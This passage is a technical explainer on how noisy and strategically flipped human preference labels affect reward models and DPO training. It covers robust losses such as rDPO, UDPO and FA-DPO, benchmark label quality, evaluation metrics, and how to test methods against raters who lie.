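The derivative of the loss is σ(Δ) − 1, so each comparison pushes Δ towards its label with a strength of 1 − σ(Δ), the probability the model gave to the opposite result. Suppose the model gives the better of two answers a 90% chance of winning. A correct label pushes that chance up with a strength of 0.1, and a wrong label pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. One wrong label cancels nine correct ones, so if 10% of the labels are wrong, the model will stay at 90% even if every honest rater prefers the same answer.

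If honest raters prefer an answer with probability p and a random share e of the labels is flipped, the model learns (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) instead of p. With p = 90% and e = 20%, it learns 74%, and the score difference shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05. As long as e is below one half, the better answer still comes first. The Borda order, which reward models follow when developers sample pairs uniformly, also stays the same, because random flips turn an item's average win rate b into (1 − 2e)b + e.

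With unlimited data, randomly flipped labels bring the answers' scores closer together but don't change their order. However, real datasets often have one label per pair, and a large network can memorise the incorrect labels.

### Training the language model directly

If β is the strength of RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, or reference model, the best possible result has a known formula:

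π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes answer y, π_ref(y) is the same probability for the reference model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

Δ = β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)]

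Putting this Δ into the pairwise loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

A wrong label in DPO directly raises the probability of the worse answer and lowers that of the better one. Training starts from the reference model, where Δ is zero for every pair, so correct and wrong labels initially have equal weight in the gradient. As the model learns the general pattern, correct labels lose weight and wrong labels gain it. Late in training, the pairs with the most weight are those on which the model and the label disagree, including many of the mislabeled pairs.

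### Losses for whole rankings

The Plackett-Luce loss for a whole ranking adds up the negative log probability of each pick:

loss = −Σ log [exp(r(k)) / Σ exp(r(j))]

The outer sum runs over the places k in the ranking, and the inner sum runs over the answers in place k and below. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) also gives a version of DPO for whole rankings, which replaces each score with β log(π/π_ref). With two answers, both ranking losses reduce to their pairwise forms.

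Each pick pushes up the score of the chosen answer by 1 minus its predicted probability, and pushes down the score of each other remaining answer by that answer's predicted probability. In the earlier example, A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose a rater reports D, A, B, C. The model gave D a 10% chance of being picked first, so the first pick pushes D up by 0.9 and pushes A, B and C down by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The later picks still put A, B and C in the right order. If the rater had only swapped C and D, the first two picks would have been correct, and the last would have pushed D up and C down by 0.67. A mistake near the top of a ranking therefore disturbs more scores than one at the bottom.

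When raters pick only a top set, the order within the set is unknown. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, builds on a loss that sums the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every order consistent with the sets. If a rater picks the best three of nine answers, 3! × 6! = 4,320 orders are consistent with that choice.

### Two corrections for random flips

Label smoothing mixes the loss on the recorded label with the loss on the reversed label:

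smoothed loss = (1 − e)L(Δ) + eL(−Δ)

Smoothing applied to DPO is called conservative DPO, or cDPO. With e = 20%, each label pushes the model towards a probability of 80% instead of 100%, which discourages it from becoming certain of any label. But smoothing adds to the distortion that flips cause. In the earlier example, flips reduced a 90% preference to 74%, and smoothing would reduce it to about 64%.

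Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead:

corrected loss = [(1 − e)L(Δ) − eL(−Δ)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, let a be the loss on the correct label and b the loss on the wrong one. The rater records the correct label with probability 1 − e and the wrong one with probability e, so the average of the top line is

(1 − e)[(1 − e)a − eb] + e[(1 − e)b − ea]
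= [(1 − e)² − e²]a = (1 − 2e)a

Dividing by 1 − 2e leaves a, the loss that clean data would have given. This method is called robust DPO (rDPO).

The correction becomes noisier as e approaches one half. A flip changes the corrected loss by Δ / (1 − 2e), so its variance is e(1 − e)Δ² / (1 − 2e)². This is 0.44Δ² with 20% of labels flipped, 6Δ² with 40%, and about 25Δ² with 45%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of language models, the error after n comparisons is at most of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters. Reaching the same bound as with clean data takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40%, and 100 times at 45%. They note that leaving out the division by 1 − 2e keeps the variance bounded and gives the same best model. However, this shrinks the average loss by the same factor as the noise, so the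 signal is no easier to find.

The correction has another weakness when each pair has only one label. The corrected loss for that label equals L(Δ) − eΔ / (1 − 2e), which keeps falling as Δ grows. A flexible enough model can therefore keep reducing the loss by becoming more certain of every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Stopping training early or limiting the size of the scores can prevent this.

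### Losses that doubt surprising labels

Another approach includes the possibility of a flip in the probability of the recorded label:

loss = −log[(1 − e)σ(Δ) + eσ(−Δ)]

This loss can't exceed log(1/e), about 1.6 when e = 20%, whereas the ordinary loss has no upper limit. If the model assigns a label a very low probability, that label has almost no effect on the training update.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two losses of this form, the Unbiased Reward Model loss (URM) for reward models and Unbiased DPO (UDPO) for language models. Both equal −log[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], with a = e / (1 − e), which differs from the loss above only by a constant. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same loss in 2024 and called it biased, because the two papers define the word differently. In the 2024 paper,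 a loss is unbiased if its average over random flips equals the clean loss, while in the 2026 paper it is unbiased if the best-fitting model recovers the clean preferences.

The table shows how each loss pushes the model on a pair of answers when the model gives the better answer a 90% chance of being preferred. Every honest rater prefers that answer, but 20% of the labels are flipped. A positive push makes the model more confident in the better answer. With clean labels, the push under the ordinary loss would be +0.10.

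| Loss | Push from a correct label | Push from a wrong label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.10 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.22 |
| Corrected (rDPO) | +0.43 | −1.23 | +0.10 |
| Flip included (UDPO) | +0.07 | −0.21 | +0.02 |

UDPO's gradients point in the right direction but are much smaller than rDPO's. Wang and colleagues also test a version that multiplies the loss by a constant to make the gradients as large as in ordinary training.

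All these methods need a value for e, which can't be estimated from the labels alone because flips and real differences in preference can produce the same data. Wang and colleagues prove that setting e too high does no harm, and they recommend a value large enough to cover the likely noise. But their proof assumes that each pair has one certain winner. If 60% of raters sincerely prefer A and 40% prefer B, setting e to 40% makes the model predict that every rater prefers A.

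Some filtering methods drop or down-weight pairs whose loss is still high early in training, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. This removes some wrong labels, but it can also remove honest judgements that are unusual or hard to learn.

### Experiments with random flips

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, two small open models, on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random, on top of any errors already in the data. GPT-5 then compared each trained model's answers with those the model gave before preference training. The table shows how often the trained Llama model won.

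| Loss | Helpfulness: 0% / 20% / 40% flipped | Summaries: 0% / 20% / 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 / 80.2 / 70.9 | 69.6 / 61.0 / 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 / 89.3 / 80.0 | 86.5 / 80.3 / 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 / 88.2 / 81.6 | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |

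UDPO did best on helpfulness at every flip rate, but on summaries with 40% of labels flipped, it scored nearly six points below Dr. DPO, an earlier noise-tolerant loss. Label smoothing barely differed from ordinary DPO, which fits the average push shown for it in the previous table.

Some of UDPO's advantage over DPO probably has little to do with correcting flipped labels. On summaries with no added flips, its win rate was 14 points higher than DPO's. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to noise already in the data. But IPO, which uses a squared loss and doesn't model flips, gained just as much. A simpler explanation is that DPO becomes overconfident on this dataset, so any loss that limits overconfidence will help.

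In the reward-model experiments, each reward model picked the best of 20 answers. With 40% of the summary labels flipped, the Llama reward model's picks won 69.1% of comparisons after ordinary training and 77.5% after URM training. With Qwen on helpfulness, the ordinary reward model's picks won only 43.9%, so the language model's default answer would have been better. URM raised this to 58.2%.

None of these losses can repair poor answers. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced Dr. DPO, added text from an untuned GPT-2-large to the data used for fine-tuning before DPO. The model trained on this data generally earned lower rewards after DPO, although the preference data had not changed.

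### When flips depend on the answers

Strategic raters flip labels selectively. Suppose a tenth of the pairs include an answer from one company, and that answer is always the worse of the two. Raters who favour the company flip 60% of the labels on these pairs and none elsewhere. The overall flip rate is 6%, but the better answer wins just 40% of the targeted comparisons. A correction for random flips estimates the honest share as (q − e) / (1 − 2e), where q is the recorded share and e is the overall flip rate. This gives about 39% for the targeted pairs, so the correction slightly increases the company's false lead.

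Wang and colleagues argue that UDPO also covers flip rates that vary by pair, provided e is at least as high as the highest of them. The flip rate must still be below one half on every pair. A single rater who always lies about a pair that nobody else judges breaks this condition, because the flip rate on that pair is 100%.

A shared bias can reverse an order even when most labels are honest. Suppose 60% of honest choices favour the shorter of two answers, and raters flip 40% of those choices but only 5% of the choices for the longer answer. Only 26% of the labels are wrong, but the shorter answer wins 38% of the time. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives example weights for cases where the two possible labels are flipped at different rates. The weights depend on how strongly honest raters prefer one answer, which the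 method estimates from the model's current scores. If training has already biased the model towards long answers, its scores will be a poor guide to which labels are reliable.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability e for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the same loss as UDPO but predicts e from features such as the answers' lengths. Training alternates between improving this prediction and improving the language model. If the predicted e exceeds one half, FA-DPO trains the model to prefer the answer that was recorded as worse.

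In their experiments, an artificial noise model scored each pair based on features of the answers and flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. They measured accuracy on unflipped test pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, counting a pair as correct if Δ favoured the preferred answer.

| Loss | Pythia-1B, no added flips | Pythia-1B, 40% flipped | Llama-3.1-8B, 40% flipped |
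|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 65.0% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 53.9% | 65.7% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% | 78.9% |

With Pythia-1B, rDPO was less accurate than random guessing, although it had held up well against 40% random flips in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments measured win rates on different models and datasets. Accuracy also fell much further than answer quality. DPO's win rate against the model before preference training fell from 67.0% with no added flips to 64.4% with 40%, but on a second dataset, HH_Golden, it fell from 87.0% to 26.9%.

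The test favoured FA-DPO because the added flips followed a pattern that its features could help predict. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, while the noise model could use others too. Even so, FA-DPO was more accurate with 40% of labels flipped than with 10% (67.2%), which suggests that the pattern was easy to learn. The length features are the average length of the answers and the absolute difference in length, so they can't directly represent a preference for longer answers. They also don't identify which company wrote an answer. Xu and colleagues' guarantees depend on each other too. The language model learns the clean preferences if the predicted flip rates are accurate, and those predictions become accurate if the language model has already learned the clean preferences.

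A set of trusted labels makes it unnecessary to model the flips. *DeDPO* (2026), which trains image generators, combines a small set of real labels with many synthetic ones. It averages the synthetic-label loss over all pairs, then adds the average real-label loss minus the average synthetic-label loss on the pairs that have both. If the average synthetic-label loss is 0.50 overall and 0.45 on the pairs with real labels, and the average real-label loss is 0.60, the combined loss is 0.50 + (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.65. The combined loss is correct on average however bad the synthetic labels are, but only if the real labels are honest and cover a representative sample of pairs.

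### Adding the rater to the loss

If the dataset records who made each comparison, a developer can give each rater their own flip rate in the loss and estimate it from their agreement with other raters, as Dawid-Skene estimation does. A rater's labels would then have no effect if their estimated rate were 50%, and would count in reverse if it were higher.

Estimating a flip rate for each rater helps against people who click at random or lie about everything, but does little about someone who lies only when a favoured brand appears. If that happens in 20 of 1,000 comparisons, the rater's flip rate is 2%, and the loss will give the 20 false labels almost full weight. The flip rate could depend on both the rater and the brand, but there would be few comparisons to estimate it from, and a rater who sincerely likes the brand would produce the same labels. Fitting separate scores to each rater,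 as the Pessimistic Median of MLEs does, avoids treating anyone's taste as error but requires many more comparisons per rater.

A developer can also change how the loss combines groups of raters. Suppose answer A wins 90% of its comparisons in one group and 10% in another of the same size, while answer B wins half its comparisons in both. Both answers average 50%, but a loss that focuses on the worst-served group favours B. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average in preference training with measures of risk, which give more weight to bad outcomes. Its framework can apply these measures to groups of annotators, prompts or competing answers. The paper reports better safety without a significant drop in win rate. However, its main analysis concerns competing answers, so it is weak evidence about disagreements between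 raters.

Protecting the worst-served group can also increase the gain from misreporting. A group that makes up 10% of raters has about 10% of the influence on an average. If the loss depends only on the worst-served group, that group can get all the influence by exaggerating how much it dislikes the current answers.

### Why trained models can still rank the pairs wrongly

A language model can reduce its DPO loss without becoming more likely to write the preferred answer than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). This is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Models such as Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

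On one dataset, four models scored 40% to 42% using raw probabilities and 53% to 54% using probabilities adjusted for length. The raw scores were lower because raters often prefer longer answers, which usually have lower probabilities. Even the adjusted scores were far below what perfect training would achieve, which was typically at least 97% for three of the four models.

DPO's reference model explains much of the shortfall. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, let c = log[π_ref(l)/π_ref(w)], which is positive when the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only if the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc) or below. Training starts with a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.13 for a pair with c = 20 and to 0.007 for a pair with c = 50.

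In practice, training usually stops before the loss gets that low. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

Flipped labels make these errors harder to correct. Even perfect training can overturn a wrong ranking only if c is less than the log odds of the recorded preference divided by β. If raters prefer an answer 90% of the time and β = 0.1, this limit is about 22. Flipping 20% of the labels at random reduces it to about 10.

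Low ranking accuracy doesn't show that preference training failed. Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, and training reduces that ratio to 100. Δ is positive, but the pair still counts as wrong. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, it rose with the win rate early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

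The models they tested date from 2023 and early 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the condition on the loss applies to any model trained with DPO. The accuracies Xu and colleagues reported in 2025 measure only whether Δ is positive, so they don't show whether ranking accuracy has improved. Xu and colleagues also tested SimPO, a variant of DPO that removes this obstacle by leaving out the reference model, but it gave no protection against wrong labels. With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, its accuracy fell from 63.6% with no added flips to 51.8% with 40% of labels flipped, about the same as DPO's.

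## Testing methods when the test data are unreliable too

Xu and colleagues measured FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs whose labels they had not flipped, but such labels can still be wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) mentions a scoring bug discovered months after UltraFeedback's release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Each kind of reference used to test a method leaves certain errors undetected.

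| Test design | Reference | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated raters | An order the researchers chose | Errors that real raters make but simulated ones don't |
| Artificial flips in real data | The labels before flipping | Errors already in the data |
| Held-out human labels | Other raters' choices | Biases that all the raters share |
| Expert or verifiable labels | A specialist's or program's check | Qualities nobody can check, such as tone |
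| Performance of the trained model | Verdicts on its answers | Biases of whoever gives the verdicts |

### Simulated raters and artificial flips

In a simulation, researchers know the true order because they chose it, but they also choose how the raters err. The simulated raters in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) compare stretches of behaviour and have five faults at once: they weigh some moments too heavily, choose partly at random, make mistakes, skip pairs of two poor options, and call close pairs equal. A method that handles all five could still fail on a fault the researchers left out.

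The amount of simulated noise also needs checking. *ABC-Align* (2026) adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the difference in reward between two options, and describes about 30% of the pairs as ambiguous. But under its settings, the differences have a standard deviation of about 6.3, so the errors would change only about 2.5% of the labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differ from the noiseless ones. Those errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, which is usually assumed when training reward models, so they are probably easier to handle than real raters' errors.

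Researchers can test a method by deliberately flipping preference labels in a real dataset, which keeps the real answers. Wu flipped up to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score difference between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

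Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, although the reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of answers increased. Wu concludes that standard accuracy hides the damage, but this result only weakly supports that claim, because accuracy had also fallen to chance with half the labels reversed.

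The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest left it mostly intact. Tests that flip labels at random may therefore underestimate the harm from raters who lie mainly about pairs with close scores.

Noise levels from different papers may not be comparable. In Wu's experiment, 50% noise means that half the labels are reversed, which leaves no information. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), it means that half the labels are arbitrary, and many of those will be right by luck. A reward model trained with this noise still scored 75.7% on RewardBench, a common test, compared with 84.3% without added noise.

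Artificial flips also add to existing errors. If 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, reversing a random 10% of all labels raises the total to 26%. Wu judged the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, but researchers had agreed with that dataset's annotators on only 63% of comparisons.

### The ceiling that noise sets

Suppose a method picks the better answer with probability a, and each test label is wrong with probability e. If their errors are independent,

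measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

because the method gets credit when it and the label are both right or both wrong. With 25% of the labels flipped, a perfect predictor scores 75%, a 90% accurate one scores 70%, and an 80% accurate one scores 65%. The flips halve the gap between any two methods. Telling them apart on the same test set then takes slightly more than four times as many pairs.

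Correcting a score for flipped labels requires a good estimate of the flip rate, e. A measured accuracy of 70% implies a true accuracy of 83% if e is 20%, but 100% if e is 30%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in common preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50%. Its estimate is the share of labels that a detection procedure flags, and some flagged labels may be honest minority views.

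Repeated questions give a more direct estimate of the ceiling. If a rater gives the same answer twice with probability R, and the two answers are independent, the best possible accuracy in predicting one answer lies between

R and (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the repeat rate for clear choices was 73.9%, so the highest achievable score on them is between 74% and 85%. The lower figure applies if the rater is certain about some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, and the upper figure applies if every pair is equally hard. The AI judge scored 59.6%, which is 40 points below a perfect score but only 14 to 25 points below the highest achievable one.

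The same formula works for two raters drawn from one population, if the method has no information about which rater made the choice it is predicting. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its reward models agreed with held-out human labels between 71.0% and 81.2% of the time. How much room for improvement remains above 81.2% depends on how often two people would agree on those pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including repeated questions, reworded questions and randomised answer orders in preference datasets, which would help developers estimate these limits.

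### How a shared bias can reward the wrong method

The ceiling assumes that the method's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. Suppose the longer answer is better in 50 of 100 test pairs. Raters label all 50 of those correctly, but in 30 of the other 50 they wrongly prefer the longer answer. A perfect predictor scores 70% on these labels, while a method that always picks the longer answer scores 80%, although it is right only half the time. If the 30 wrong labels had been spread at random across all 100 pairs, that method would have scored about 50%.

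*ABC-Align* simulates a labeller with a consistent bias by adding a fixed set of false weights to the true ones. If the false weights are as large as the true ones and unrelated to them, the labeller is wrong on 25% of pairs. A perfect predictor then scores 75% against the labeller's answers, while a method with exactly the same bias scores 100%. Adding more test pairs would only make the biased method's false advantage look more certain.

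One defence is to remove cues that a method could exploit, such as length. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-written research reports only when their lengths are within 10% of each other. This prevents a method from gaining much by counting words, but it doesn't address biases the designers haven't thought of.

### How recent benchmarks get their labels

Most preference benchmarks get their labels synthetically or automatically, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2*. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses different labelling methods for different subjects. On most subjects, a reward model must pick the one correct answer from four, so guessing scores 25%. A program checks whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". For mathematics, the researchers use majority voting to find correct answers, then check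 every example by hand. For factual accuracy, they keep a label only if two AI judges agree, and they spot-check the results. Errors that both judges make can survive.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* relies more heavily on AI judges. It contains 331 sets of two, three or four reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports using detailed rubrics, and K2-Thinking rescored some of them. PhD holders and PhD students then removed the sets on which they completely disagreed with the AI scores. The remaining sets therefore overstate how often AI judges and people agree.

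GPT-4.1 (91.9%), Kimi K2 (87.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (81.9%) scored highest on pairs. All three come from the same companies as the models that produced the labels, so shared errors could explain their lead. But the evidence for this is weak, because a Qwen model was only one pair behind Gemini and beat both GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 at picking the best of three reports.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) rebuilt its preference labels with other AI judges, which preserved the direction of 91.7% of pairs and reversed only 1.2%. The labels therefore depend little on which judge produced them, but the judges could also agree because they share a bias. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) includes a double-blind human check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs, or about 67. People agreed with each other and with the automatic labels about 80% of the time. By the formula above, the highest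 possible accuracy in predicting one person's choice would be between 80% and 89%. With so few pairs checked, the 80% could easily be off by five points or more.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) creates labels by controlling how answers are written. Gemini 3 Flash writes one answer to meet a particular user's criteria and another to avoid them. People rated the preferred answers as more helpful (4.89 to 4.97 out of 5, against 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones), although Ma and colleagues say the two differ only in how well they suit the user. A reward model can therefore identify many preferred answers without knowing anything about the user. The best model scored 72% to 76% in the main test, even though the models didn't see the users' profiles.

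The source of the labels and the subject matter can greatly change a model's score. The table shows how one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored on four tests.

| Test | Source of labels | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | Programs, AI judges and people, depending on the subject | 84.1% | 25% on most subjects |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* held-out set | People | 81.2% | 50% |
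| *DeepResearch RewardBench*, pairs | AI judges with rubrics, then human screening | 68.1% | 50% |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Instructions given to the model that wrote the answers | 66.6% to 71.9% | 50% |

### From benchmark scores to trained models

Developers mainly want to know whether a reward model will help them produce better answers. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests. The quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the models' scores on *RewardBench 2*.

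The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 of the reward models. Those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse results because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

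Measurements of final performance are also only as reliable as the method of judging it. Ma and colleagues graded trained models' answers with an AI judge that used the same personal criteria as their benchmark. This gave their benchmark an advantage over two other benchmarks whose labels were based on different criteria. They also compared only six reward models, several with overlapping confidence intervals, so the ranking of those models is uncertain.

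### What different metrics reward

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs a method puts in the recorded order. Kendall tau rescales it to run from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one:

τ = 1 − 4d / (K(K−1))

where d is the Kendall tau distance and K is the number of items. Neither metric cares where in the ranking a mistake occurs. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) does. It divides each item's value by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the best total possible. The table uses a true order of A, B, C, D, with values of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

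| Predicted order | Kendall tau | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| A, B, D, C | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| D, C, B, A | −1 | 0.61 |
| Average random order | 0 | 0.81 |

NDCG suits a developer who will use only the top answer, but it can be high even when two rankings agree only weakly overall. Ma and colleagues report an NDCG of 0.92 between their benchmark's ranking of six reward models and the models' ranking when used to pick answers. Spearman's ρ, which compares positions throughout the list, was only 0.26 for the same rankings. With six models, chance alone would produce a ρ at least that high about a third of the time.

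A stricter metric counts a ranking as correct only if every item is in the right place. On *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best of four reports 81% of the time but got the full order right only 31% of the time. Noise sharply lowers the highest achievable score on this metric. If raters follow a Mallows model and order neighbouring items correctly 75% of the time, even a perfect predictor would match a rater's full ranking of four items only 35% of the time.

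None of these metrics measures whether a model is as uncertain as the raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and one model gives A a 60% chance while another gives it 95%. Both models predict A, so both match 60% of the votes. Their average squared errors are 0.24 and 0.36, so squared error correctly favours the first model. Checking calibration requires several votes per pair or many pairs with similar predictions. Even a well-calibrated model, however, reproduces any careless or dishonest votes in the data.

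An online learner's regret depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a learner satisfies 70% of users, the best single chatbot version would satisfy 72%, and the best version for each prompt would satisfy 85%. The learner's regret is 2 percentage points against the best single version and 15 against the best version for each prompt. Regret also depends on whose preferences are counted. Suppose version A gives 70% of users a benefit of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, while version B gives everyone 0.6. Always choosing A has no regret when benefits are averaged over all users, but the smaller group gets 0.5 less per round than it would from B.

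Label noise distorts regret too. If researchers calculate dueling regret from recorded win rates, independently flipping 25% of the labels halves it, making every learner look better. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes up to 80% of the training pairs ambiguous in simulations, but avoids this problem by measuring regret on uncontaminated pairs. Regret rose as the share of ambiguous pairs increased.

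### When a few votes decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found the two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena without trying every combination. The method fits a Bradley-Terry model, then estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked chatbots. It removes the most influential votes and fits the model again to confirm that the order has changed. This check makes it certain that the rankings it identifies as fragile are fragile, but the method can miss others.

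| Ranking | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

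In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because the Bradley-Terry model gives them a very low probability. Removing these votes would be a mistake if they were honest, since a user may have had a good reason to prefer the weaker model's answer.

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But its ranking covers only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would also make it stable. The basketball result shows that a ranking can be fragile even when the recorded results contain no errors. The test looks for the removals that would change the ranking most, so it doesn't show how much the ranking would change if a few random votes were missing.

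### Validating an AI judge when several answers are acceptable

Teams usually test an AI judge by how often it agrees with a single human label for each item. This can favour the wrong judge when more than one label is reasonable. Suppose 20 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly harmless, and 40 could reasonably be labelled either way. Raters who have to pick one label call the unclear ones harmless. One judge gets all the clear cases right but calls the unclear ones toxic, so it agrees with the raters 60% of the time. Another calls everything harmless and agrees 80% of the time, although it misses every clearly toxic comment.

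*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable. In the example, the first judge would then give an acceptable label to all 100 comments and the second judge to 80. Adding a "maybe" option can achieve the same result on a yes-or-no question.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the case with the largest difference, the judge chosen by its agreement with forced choices performed 31% worse than the judge chosen with the new method. The 2025 version also models raters' errors, but it assumes that every rater has the same error rates, which would not hold if some were lying.

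*RewardBench 2* addresses the same problem with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one. It also gets credit if the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

### What a test with strategic raters needs

Tests that flip choices at random can't show whether a method discourages lying, because random flips don't serve a goal. Simulated attackers do have a goal, but they usually follow a fixed plan. Suppose a platform drops raters who agree with the panel on fewer than 65% of pairs, and honest raters agree on 80%. An attacker that reverses every choice would agree on 20% and be easy to remove. A person who knows the rule could reverse only the 5% of choices that involve a favoured brand, which would leave their agreement at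 77%, and they would not be dropped.

A realistic test needs raters who understand the rule, have something to gain from the result, and can change tactics as they learn what works. Researchers also need to know what each rater would have reported honestly, and they need a comparison group with no reason to lie.

Many experiments with people lack at least one of these features. The ICML authors knew that their rankings would not affect decisions, and most studies of the Bayesian truth serum didn't explain the payment formula. In Wu's study, 50 online raters saw answers they had rejected presented as the ones they had chosen, and they failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials. This suggests that asking raters to review their own labels is a poor way to catch errors, but these raters had no stake in which answer won.

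*Trick or Treat*, the Halloween game, largely meets these requirements. But its players reported single observations instead of rankings, and the experiment tested payments rather than rules for combining reports. Voters in Kiribati's Borda elections have a stake in the outcome and can adapt, but researchers can only infer their sincere rankings.

Researchers could test ranking rules in a laboratory by assigning participants their preferences. They might privately promise a participant $4 if B wins, $3 if A wins, $1 if C wins and nothing if D wins. The participant's sincere ranking is B, A, C, D, and researchers could count how often participants rank A below C or D to help B win, both under a Borda count and under a rule designed to resist manipulation. Repeated rounds would give participants time to find better tactics, and a group paid a flat fee would show how often people depart from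 the assigned order by mistake. Since participants wouldn't have to read or judge any answers, the experiment would measure strategic misreporting but not low effort.
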